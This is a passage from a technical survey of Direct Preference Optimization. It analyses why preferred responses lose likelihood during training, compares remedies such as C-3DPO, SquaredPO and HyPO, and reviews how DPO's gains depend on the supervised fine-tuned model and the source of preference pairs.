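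The identity does not imply that preferred responses become less likely. The average is negative for all three policies in the first section's table (−1.73 for A, −0.03 for B and −0.87 for C), yet the preferred response became more likely under B and C. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this gap and fill it by assuming that SFT was run on the preferred responses alone, as developers often do, and that it worked perfectly. Under that assumption, samples from the reference model have the same distribution as the preferred responses, so the preferred responses must also lose log-probability on average.

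SFT is never perfect, but the argument extends to the imperfect case. Let $p^+$ be the distribution that the preferred responses come from. Adding and subtracting $\log p^+$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^+}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(p^+\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(p^+\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the error after SFT, and the second is the same error after DPO. The average log-likelihood of preferred responses rises only if DPO brings the model closer to $p^+$ than SFT did, and it can't rise by more than the error after SFT. If that error is 5, the average log-ratio can be at most 5, and if the error is zero, any change to the model makes the average log-ratio negative.

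Both formulas apply to fresh samples, whereas DPO pushes up the likelihood of particular training responses. A model can make those responses more likely while making others from the same source less likely, as happens when SFT overfits. The argument is therefore stronger for held-out preferred responses than for those in the training pairs.

The identity also isn't specific to DPO, since adding random noise to the weights would lower the average log-ratio of the reference model's samples. So the identity makes a fall unsurprising, but it doesn't determine how large the fall is or where the probability goes.

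### Good SFT makes a fall more likely

If this argument is right, better SFT on the preferred responses increases the chance of likelihood displacement, because it leaves their likelihood less room to rise. This is the opposite of what one would expect if poor SFT caused the fall.

The Reddit experiment of Rafailov and colleagues is consistent with this, since the implicit rewards of preferred responses fell after SFT and stayed above zero without it. They report the same contrast for Contrastive Preference Learning, a related method, on a robotic bin-picking task, where implicit rewards fell after SFT and rose without it. Ren and Sutherland's finding that log-probabilities fell faster after ten epochs of SFT than after one is also consistent with this.

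But the likelihood of preferred responses can fall without prior SFT on them. Razin and colleagues saw this in base models. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, trained three small coding models on pairs that differed in correctness or efficiency, and the preferred responses became less likely whether or not SFT came before DPO. The KL argument can explain the runs without SFT only if the preferred responses already resembled the model's own output.

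On-policy pairs do resemble it, whatever SFT used. Suppose both responses in a fresh pair are independent samples from the reference model. Each has an average log-ratio of $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ before anyone labels them. Labelling one as preferred splits the two averages by the margin without changing their sum, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log-ratio of }y^+]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[m]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

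The preferred response becomes less likely on average when the divergence exceeds half the margin. This may explain an awkward result in the mathematics experiments of Yan and colleagues, where preferred responses became less likely only in the on-policy runs. In the 13B run, the preferred and dispreferred responses lost 0.050 and 0.059 per token. Their average loss was 0.0545, while half the margin was 0.0045. The formula is not exact here, because the pairs were the best and worst of eight samples and came from the 33B model. But it predicts a fall in the setting where the squeezing effect should be weakest.

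### One equation for two probabilities

The other argument starts from the fact that the loss depends only on the margin. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, treat DPO as a classifier that must pick the preferred response out of each pair. Suppose the target is to pick it with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1. The loss on a pair is then lowest when

$$\pi_\theta(y^+|x)=\eta\,\pi_\theta(y^-|x),\qquad \eta=\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}.$$

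This is one equation with two unknowns. In their example, $\beta=1$, $\varepsilon=1/11$, and the reference model gives the two responses probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, so $\eta=20$. The equation holds if the probabilities rise to 0.4 and 0.02, and also if they fall to 0.004 and 0.0002.

At more usual values of $\beta$, the preferred response's probability can vary much more than the dispreferred response's. With $\beta=0.1$, $\eta$ is 20 billion, so the dispreferred response's probability can't exceed one in 20 billion, while the preferred response's can be anything from just above zero to almost one.

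Ordinary DPO has $\varepsilon=0$, so the loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows and never reaches its minimum. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the case where each response has its own adjustable score and appears in only one pair. A policy then minimises the loss, in the limit, if it gives no probability to any dispreferred response and more than zero to every preferred one, so it can put nearly all its probability on responses that appear in no pair. Yin and colleagues give an example with three responses.

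According to Fisch and colleagues, changing $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches such a solution, but not which solutions minimise the loss. They attribute the problem to having only one judgement per pair. A response that wins its only comparison has a 100% win rate, which the Bradley-Terry model can match only with an infinite difference in reward.

### Where gradient descent goes

Knowing which policies minimise the loss is not enough to predict which one training will find. Fisch and colleagues treat the policy as a lookup table, so DPO cannot make a preferred response less likely in their setting. Full-batch gradient descent from the reference model moves probability towards the preferred responses until they have nearly all of it. The collapsed policies also minimise the loss, but training moves away from them.

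Fisch and colleagues also study a model that does collapse. Their bag-of-words model has one score per word, used at every position. Suppose its vocabulary is "very", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first, and DPO trains it to prefer "very good" to "very bad". "Very" appears once in each response, so its score stays the same, while the score of "good" rises and that of "bad" falls by equal amounts. The table shows how the probabilities of three two-word responses change.

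| Rise in score of "good" | "very good" (preferred) | "very bad" (dispreferred) | "good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.443 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.751 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 0.987 |

The preferred response's probability rises at first and then collapses, and the model ends up writing "good good". Fisch and colleagues prove that, in general, probability moves toward responses made up only of the words that most distinguish the preferred response from the dispreferred one. They also prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls throughout training, though the probability itself can rise for a while, as it does here.

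Both models use the same loss, but only the bag-of-words model shares its scores across positions. The collapse therefore requires shared parameters as well as a loss that allows it.

Results on real models also count against the idea that the loss forces the likelihood of preferred responses to fall. That likelihood rose when Mistral 7B was trained on UltraFeedback, and it rose in six of the eight runs by Yan and colleagues.

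### Two objectives with the same loss

Pipano and colleagues make the strongest case against the objective. They change the RLHF objective so that the KL penalty covers only the responses that appear in the preference data for a prompt. The model can then move probability to any other response without penalty. Nobody would choose this objective, but it leads to exactly the same DPO loss as the original.

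The derivation explains why. At the optimum of either objective, moving a little probability between $y^+$ and $y^-$ must not help. Both objectives penalise these two responses in the same way, so both give

$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}.$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss, and the responses outside the data never enter.

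The solutions of the altered objective look bad, however. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as every response in it, then every response in the data ends up with at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. When a single best response outside the data has reward $\hat r$, a response $y$ in the data ends up at

$$\pi(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\hat r)/\beta-1}.$$

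The factor $1/e$ comes from the penalty on a single response, which is proportional to $t\log t$, where $t$ is the response's probability divided by its reference probability. That expression is lowest at $t=1/e$. When $t$ is above $1/e$, moving probability from $y$ to the better response outside the data reduces the penalty without lowering the reward. They consider the condition on rewards mild, since most prompts have only two responses in the data and a vast number outside it.

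The next table applies both objectives to the three-response example from the first section, in which the reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The preferred response has a reward of 0.1, the dispreferred one has a reward of 0, and $\beta=0.1$.

| Reward of third response | Penalty covers | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | all responses | 0.535 | 0.197 | 0.268 |
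| 0.1 | the pair only | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.799 |
| 0.3 | all responses | 0.198 | 0.073 | 0.730 |
| 0.3 | the pair only | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.973 |

All four policies have a margin of 1 and the same DPO loss. When the third response is only as good as the preferred one, the proper objective raises the preferred response's probability, while the altered objective cuts it to 37% of its starting value. The lemma therefore shows that the loss allows a collapse, but not that it forces one, because the same loss fits the proper objective equally well and gradient descent takes the same path whichever objective we assume.

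In the third row, where a much better response exists, the proper objective also halves the probability of the preferred one. In general, it lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below $\beta\log Z(x)$, and a response can win its comparison and still be below that level. Some displacement would therefore occur even if RLHF worked exactly as intended.

### Adding the missing constraint

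If the trouble is one equation for two unknowns, a second equation should help. Asadi and colleagues require that

$$\varphi(\pi_\theta(y^+|x))+\varphi(\pi_\theta(y^-|x))=\varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x))+\varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x))$$

for some increasing or decreasing function $\varphi$. The two probabilities then can't both rise or both fall, so a positive margin means that the preferred response gains and the dispreferred one loses. They call the method C-3DPO, and later C2-DPO.

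They try two versions of $\varphi$. With the logarithm, the two log-ratios must sum to zero, so a margin of 23 would raise the preferred response's log-probability by 11.5. With the identity function, the pair's total probability stays fixed, so the preferred response can gain at most the probability the dispreferred one had. If both started equally likely, the preferred response's probability can at most double, which adds only 0.69 to its log-probability. This version prevents a collapse, but for a long response it hardly promotes the preferred response.

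In practice, they add a penalty for breaking the constraint instead of enforcing it. In the squared version with the logarithm, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)^2,$$

with $\lambda=0.0002$. That sounds negligible, but the sum inside the square can be large. For log-ratios of −12 and −26, the penalty pushes both responses up with a weight of 0.015, while DPO's own weight at $\beta=0.1$ is about 0.020. The push up on the preferred response nearly doubles, and the push down on the dispreferred one shrinks by about three quarters.

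Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the results with DPO's on 200 held-out prompts. The versions with the logarithm did best. They also scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO and three other methods designed to prevent the fall, including the one from *Smaug*. On a summarisation task with GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, the advantage appeared at higher sampling temperatures. These experiments measure answer quality, so they don't show whether the penalty kept preferred responses likely. Asadi and colleagues also say that raising the preferred response's probability doesn't always give the best model.

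Fisch and colleagues take a different approach, reward model distillation. They first train a separate reward model, then fit the language model's margins to its scores. If $\Delta r$ is the reward model's score for one response minus its score for the other, and $m$ is the margin between the same two responses in the same order, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta r-\beta m)^2\big].$$

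Every margin now has a finite target, so increasing a margin beyond its target no longer lowers the loss. They prove that the loss recovers the proper RLHF solution if the training pairs cover all possible responses. With only two responses per prompt, though, the loss still depends only on the margin. Policies A and C in the first section have the same margin, so they also have the same distillation loss.

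Their "pessimistic" variants do address this by adding a multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ to the loss. This term is the average fall in log-probability over the reference model's samples, by the identity of Rafailov and colleagues. In the three-response example, the policy that minimises this term at a margin of 2.30 has probabilities of 0.727, 0.073 and 0.2. The third response keeps its original probability and the pair keeps its total of 0.8, as with the identity version of the C-3DPO constraint.

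Fisch and colleagues tested these methods for robustness but not for displacement. They trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts, using sets of 30,000 pairs of summaries. The longer summary was preferred in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the set. The distilled models, especially the pessimistic ones, earned significantly higher rewards than DPO when the data had a length bias and similar rewards when it didn't.

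### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty in the RLHF objective instead of adding a term to the loss. They replace the KL divergence with

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right),$$

which is the KL divergence when $f(t)=t\log t$. For other choices of $f$, the limit of $1/e$ in their lemma becomes the value of $t$ at which $f$ is lowest. They therefore look for a function whose minimum is at 1 or above and settle on $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ again standing for the two responses' probabilities divided by their reference probabilities, the resulting loss, SquaredPO, is

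$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{x_1}\log x_1-\frac{\beta}{x_2}\log x_2\right)\right].$$

This is DPO with $\beta$ divided by each response's own ratio. If the preferred response's probability halves, its effective $\beta$ doubles, and the upward push on its log-probability becomes 3.4 times as strong as at the start, ignoring the weight that both responses share.

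The loss also discourages large increases in the preferred response's likelihood. The expression $(\log x_1)/x_1$ is highest at $x_1=e$, so if the preferred response becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, further training pushes its likelihood back down. The loss also reaches a low value after much smaller changes in likelihood than DPO's loss requires. With $\beta=0.01$, as in the experiments, making the dispreferred response 57 times less likely lowers the loss as much as a margin of 230 does under DPO. SquaredPO thus limits displacement partly by keeping the model close to its starting point.

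Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on a dataset of Reddit summaries, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% continued to become less likely in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by much less, and the most extreme falls disappeared.

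The percentages don't measure how far the responses fell. A response that lost 20 in log-probability and later regained 0.1 would not count as continuing to fall. The DPO figure also depends heavily on the setting. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, it was 35.57%, against 1.64% for SquaredPO. So nearly two thirds of the preferred responses that fell in DPO's first epoch rose in at least one later epoch, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that steadily drives their likelihood to zero.

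The table compares the Llama models' answers, with GPT-4-family models as judges. It includes χPO, an earlier method that adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty and has its minimum at 0.57. The benchmark scores are from models trained for one epoch.

| | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against starting model, 1 epoch | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Same, 2 epochs | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
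| Same, 4 epochs | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 24.5% | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.924 | 7.900 | 7.925 |

DPO clearly got worse with more training, while SquaredPO did not. But SquaredPO's win rate stayed within about one point of 50% throughout, which is what an unchanged model would score against itself. After one epoch, the three methods were almost tied on every measure. The experiment shows that SquaredPO avoids the damage of overtraining, but not that it learns more from the preferences than DPO. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings for all three methods, so SquaredPO might do better with settings tuned for it.

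## How much DPO depends on the supervised fine-tuned model

Better SFT models usually lead to better models after DPO, but this is weak evidence that the improvement from DPO depends on the SFT model. Suppose two SFT models score 40 and 50 on a test, and DPO raises them to 45 and 55. The final scores depend on the SFT model, but DPO added five points to both. DPO would depend on SFT in a stronger sense if it added less to the weaker model, and showing that requires comparing each model's scores before and after DPO.

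### What a weak SFT model can spoil

A weak SFT model can be a bad starting point for DPO because it may give good answers very low probabilities. To isolate this effect, one could run DPO from several SFT models with the same preference pairs and the same frozen reference model, then compare the gains. The margins would no longer all start at zero, but the DPO loss doesn't require that.

The supervised fine-tuned model can also be a bad reference. If it gives the dispreferred response a much higher probability than the preferred one, the margin can become large while the trained model is still more likely to produce the dispreferred response. An experiment could test this by changing only the reference and keeping the starting model and preference pairs the same.

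The pairs may also look nothing like the SFT model's own outputs. DPO then shifts the odds between two responses that the model would almost never write, which helps only if the change carries over to the responses it does write. The right test holds the starting model and the reference model fixed and varies the source of the responses, ideally keeping the difference in quality within each pair the same.

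Very few experiments isolate a single way in which DPO depends on the SFT model. Replacing that model in an ordinary DPO run changes both the starting point and the reference, and usually also changes how well the model matches the preference pairs.

### DPO without SFT

In the best-known early test, reported in *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran DPO on UltraFeedback from both the pretrained Mistral 7B and the same model after one epoch of SFT on chat data. On MT-Bench, SFT alone scored 6.64, SFT followed by DPO scored 7.00, and DPO without SFT scored 4.76.

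DPO could not replace SFT in that setting. But the experiment compares some SFT with none, so it can't show how good the SFT has to be. More SFT wasn't always better, since longer DPO training made the model worse when SFT had lasted more than one epoch.

Saeidi and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, extended the comparison to several variants of DPO and 13 benchmarks. They tested the methods with SFT, without it, and starting from an instruction-tuned model. Starting from the instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness, but the methods did little for complex reasoning.

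Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, blamed DPO's poor results on a mismatch between the model's outputs and the preference pairs. On SafeRLHF, DPO gave safer models when they first ran SFT on the safe responses in the preference data than when they started from SFT on general instructions. However, the additional SFT also taught safe answers directly, so some of the improvement may not have come from DPO.

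### Five epochs of SFT instead of one

Li, Yu and Wang (2026) report in *From SFT to RL* that the SFT model has a large effect on the final score. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Their SFT data were analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which a judge model filtered for correctness. Each test problem contains a vulnerable piece of code and its patched version. The model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw in the vulnerable version and recognises that the patched version no longer has it.

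DPO's score was 34.9% higher in relative terms when it started from five epochs of SFT instead of one. The improvement for ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, was 14.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO needs good SFT more than ORPO does. In their final comparison, SFT alone scored 14.95%, ORPO 15.13% and DPO 16.94%.

If those final scores come from DPO started from the five-epoch model, DPO started from the one-epoch model scored about 12.6%. DPO added 2.0 points to the stronger SFT model, so its contribution grew with SFT only if the one-epoch SFT model scored above about 10.6%. If that model scored lower, DPO's contribution shrank, and better SFT accounts for the whole improvement in the final score. The 34.9% figure doesn't show which happened, because it is based only on final scores.

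The pairs probably changed as well, because in this pipeline the SFT model generates eight responses to each problem and the judge sorts them into preferred and dispreferred ones. A stronger SFT model would therefore give DPO different pairs as well as a better starting point and reference. ORPO's pairs typically come from the teacher model, so they need not change with the SFT model. That could explain some of ORPO's lower sensitivity to the SFT model, apart from any effect of its loss.

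Li and colleagues did compare gains for GRPO, which samples new responses throughout training. These gains shrank as SFT went on, and GRPO scored 9.1% lower when it started from a model with five epochs of SFT than from one with three. Their explanation is that too much SFT makes the model's responses less varied, so GRPO has fewer successful attempts to learn from. The SFT model with the best score is therefore not always the best starting point for further training.

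### Studies that report the gain

Two other studies give the scores needed to calculate DPO's own contribution.

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In each preference pair, the preferred response was the correct label and the dispreferred response was the wrong one. They ran DPO after three epochs of SFT, after nine epochs, and after SFT with LoRA.

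Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, compared three SFT datasets on Llama-3.1-8B: the existing Tulu SFT data and SmolTalk, and TuluTalk, which they selected from both. They then ran DPO on the three SFT models with the same preference data and settings. The table gives the Llama models' accuracy on the question task and their average over 14 benchmarks.

| Task | SFT | SFT score | After DPO | Gain |
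|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching questions | LoRA | 87.70 | 88.48 | +0.78 |
| Matching questions | 3 epochs | 89.24 | 89.77 | +0.53 |
| Matching questions | 9 epochs | 89.87 | 90.05 | +0.18 |
| 14 benchmarks | Tulu data | 50.32 | 51.89 | +1.57 |
| 14 benchmarks | SmolTalk | 51.38 | 52.96 | +1.58 |
| 14 benchmarks | TuluTalk | 51.62 | 53.08 | +1.46 |

In both studies, a better SFT model led to a better final model, but the gain from DPO was not appreciably larger when the SFT model was better. On the question task, DPO improved the weakest SFT model the most.

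Each GPT-2 result comes from a single run, and the smallest gain is roughly the size of the sampling error for about 40,000 test questions. DPO also used the same labelled data as SFT, so it gave the less-trained model more training on those labels, which could help it catch up.

The task also makes DPO unusually similar to SFT. The model assigns probabilities to only two labels, $p$ for the correct one and $1-p$ for the wrong one. Feng and Yang write the loss without a reference model, and at $\beta=1$ it becomes

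$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\log p,$$

which is exactly the SFT loss. They used $\beta=0.2$, which gives a different curve with the same aim. This explains why DPO without any SFT reached 89.46%, close to the best SFT result, when it had failed badly for Zephyr. There was no language to learn, since the model only had to choose a label.

The Llama experiment is closer to normal practice. The three SFT models' average scores differed by 1.3 points before DPO and by 1.2 after. The model trained on the Tulu data gained no more from DPO than the one trained on SmolTalk, even though the preference data should have suited it best, since some of the responses were sampled from Tulu's own SFT model.

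The SFT data affected which skills DPO improved, though not how much it improved the average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO lowered the Tulu model's score by 4.9 points and raised the SmolTalk model's by 1.0. On MATH, a harder set, it raised the Tulu model's score by 8.5 points and the SmolTalk model's by 2.2.

All three datasets are large and carefully built, with between 0.8 and 1.04 million examples. The experiment suggests that small differences among good SFT models persist after DPO. It doesn't test a very weak SFT model, for which the criticism by Feng and colleagues would matter most.

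### When the reference favours the wrong response

The margin is $m=d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}}$, where $d_\theta$ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one under the trained model, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. If $d_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, the margin can be positive while $d_\theta$ is still negative.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that described gradient entanglement, call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, $\beta=1$, $d_{\text{ref}}=-3$ and $d_\theta=-1$. The margin is 2, so the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in DPO's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, yet the model still gives the dispreferred response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one.

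At the more usual $\beta=0.1$, the factor for the same pair is 0.45, so DPO has hardly slowed down. The problem becomes serious when the reference model gives the rejected response a far higher probability than the preferred one. With $d_{\text{ref}}=-50$, the factor falls to 0.007 by the time the two responses are equally likely.

Differences of that size can come from length alone. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a preferred response of 200 tokens and a dispreferred one of 150 give $d_{\text{ref}}=-50$. The difference is negative here because the preferred response is longer, not because the reference model favors the worse answer.

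A stronger reference reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues measured $d_{\text{ref}}$ on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even for a version already trained on preferences, $d_{\text{ref}}$ was negative for about 45% of pairs. Differences in length presumably explain some of these negative values, so the 45% doesn't measure how often the reference misjudges quality.

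Their remedy, HyPO, ignores the reference when it favours the dispreferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_\theta-\max\{0,d_{\text{ref}}\})\big)\right].$$

For a pair with $d_{\text{ref}}=-50$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor now starts at 0.993 and is still 0.5 when the two responses become equally likely. When $d_{\text{ref}}$ is positive or zero, the loss is the same as DPO's.

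Yuan and colleagues trained the same SFT model with DPO and with HyPO, using the same data and settings. The preferred response had the higher probability in 55.9% of held-out pairs after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. In a direct comparison on AlpacaEval 2, HyPO's answers beat DPO's 56% of the time.

The full version of HyPO also uses a better reference model, which has already been trained with SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference. It also adds a constant that increases the required margin. The next table shows the effect of putting the ordinary reference back. "Base" means the pretrained Llama-3-8B after SFT on chat data, and "Instruct" means Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The figures are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, length-controlled first and then raw.

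| | Base, controlled | Base, raw | Instruct, controlled | Instruct, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO, better reference | 34.7% | 33.6% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| HyPO, ordinary reference | 29.3% | 27.1% | 45.3% | 45.9% |
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 40.9% | 41.3% |

The first two rows nearly isolate the effect of the reference model, since they use the same starting models and preference pairs. The better reference improved results by 4.1 points on average, with a larger gain for the Base model than for the Instruct model. This fits the idea that the reference matters most when SFT was weaker. But the better reference had already been trained on preferences, so the result does not show that more SFT would produce an equally good reference.

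Replacing the reference model during training can also help. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) split their preference data for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a vision-language model, into three parts and updated the reference as training moved through them. This scored 61.01 on their own benchmark, compared with 59.27 for a single run with a fixed reference. Each new reference also resets the margin to zero and returns DPO's updates to their initial strength, so the model can move further from where it began. This may explain the gain better than the quality of the new references does.

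### Pairs written by weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that responses from weaker models can be useful in preference pairs even when imitating them does harm. This suggests that pairs don't have to resemble the SFT model's own best outputs.

They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. In the remaining pairs, the preferred response was better than the dispreferred one but came from a weaker model than the one being trained. They then trained on these pairs with DPO and, separately, on only the preferred responses with SFT. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

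| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on preferred responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Geng and colleagues argue that DPO learns from the difference between the two responses, so neither has to be good. In a test where the artificial goal was to write more bold section headings, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading.

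Reversing the preference lowered the number to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it stayed at about 6. So the direction of the difference between the responses caused the change. The model went far beyond the responses it was trained to prefer, which is useful when more is better but harmful otherwise.

The same idea worked with a subtler difference between responses. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, even though it never saw a response better than it could already write. Training with the preference reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7.

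These gains are small, but Geng and colleagues also tried the method at full scale, using Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and the prompts from Tulu 3's preference data. The original recipe used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters, graded by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues instead labeled the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model matched the official Tulu 3 model on 11 benchmarks.

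They found that the preferred responses should not be much worse than the starting model's own, and that when they meet this standard, the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matters most.

The results are strong evidence against the view that DPO needs pairs close to the model's own outputs. They do not show that DPO can work without good SFT, because every starting model was already a capable assistant. A model that has learned to follow instructions can perhaps learn from the difference between two mediocre answers, but a poorly trained one might not be able to.

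### SFT on the preferred responses

The oldest remedy for a mismatch is to run SFT on the preferred responses before DPO. Yu and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, DPO with an added SFT loss, and SFT followed by DPO on their image-and-text model, using MMPR, a preference dataset collected for a different family of models. SFT followed by DPO gave the most stable training, the lowest final loss, and the highest share of pairs with a positive margin.

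They infer that DPO is sensitive to the mismatch between model and data. However, SFT also replaced the reference model, so the margins in the last run are measured relative to a different model. A lower DPO loss doesn't necessarily mean better answers, and the comparison includes only training curves, with no test scores to show whether the final models differed in quality.

SFT on the preferred responses harms a model when those responses are worse than what it already writes. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 7.8 points. The harm was milder in *Zephyr*. After SFT on chat data, a second round of SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 6.19, while DPO raised it to 7.00.

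So this remedy makes sense for a model that is only pretrained or lacks the relevant skill, as long as the preferred responses are good. It can make an already strong model lose abilities that DPO would have kept. It also makes a later fall in the likelihood of those responses more probable, according to the KL argument. Ren and Sutherland's extended version, SFT on both responses, has the same weakness when both are poor.

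### On-policy pairs

Sampling the preference pairs from the model itself, known as on-policy sampling, removes the mismatch between the pairs and the model without further SFT. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* argued in 2024 that on-policy sampling matters most when good responses are unlikely under the reference model. Yan and colleagues also got better results in mathematics with on-policy pairs.

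Recent results show that on-policy pairs can also make a model worse. Yu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct and formed pairs in two ways, keeping the starting model and training recipe the same. One method used only the outcome, while the other used a checklist written for each question, which a judge model applied to each response point by point.

| | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA (charts) | M3CoT (reasoning) | Average |
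|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| On-policy pairs, outcome | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| On-policy pairs, checklist | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

The model itself generated both sets, yet training on one lowered its score by 5.3 points and training on the other raised it by 1.6. The results differ because the preferred responses were chosen differently. A response can reach the correct final answer through bad reasoning, and preferring that response rewards the bad reasoning too. Together with the delta learning results, this suggests that a reliable difference in quality between the two responses matters more than where they came from.

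On-policy sampling also brings back a dependence on SFT. To make a pair, the model must produce at least one good response. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 83% chance of producing at least one good response, while a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 34% chance. With 32 attempts, the weaker model's chance rises to 81%. Sampling more can make up for a weak SFT model, up to a point. A model that solves one problem in a thousand would have only a 3% chance of producing a good response in 32 attempts.

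Off-policy pairs don't have this limit, since another model can supply the good response. This may be why the two sources work best in different conditions. A weak model may need examples it couldn't have written, while a strong one can learn from its own mistakes.

### ORPO and CPO

Some methods try to avoid the problem by building SFT into the loss and dropping the reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, add a term based on odds to the SFT loss. Let $p^+$ be the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the preferred response, and $p^-$ the same for the dispreferred one. The loss is

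$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p^++\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p^+}{1-p^+}-\log\frac{p^-}{1-p^-}\right)\right].$$

The first term is the SFT loss, averaged over tokens. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, raises the odds of the preferred response relative to those of the dispreferred one. Training requires no frozen reference model and can start from a pretrained model.

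When $p^+$ and $p^-$ are both 0.5 and $\lambda=0.1$, the value Li and colleagues used, ORPO pushes $\log p^+$ up with a weight of 1.1 and $\log p^-$ down with a weight of 0.1. It is mostly SFT with a small correction, whereas DPO pushes both log-probabilities with equal weight.

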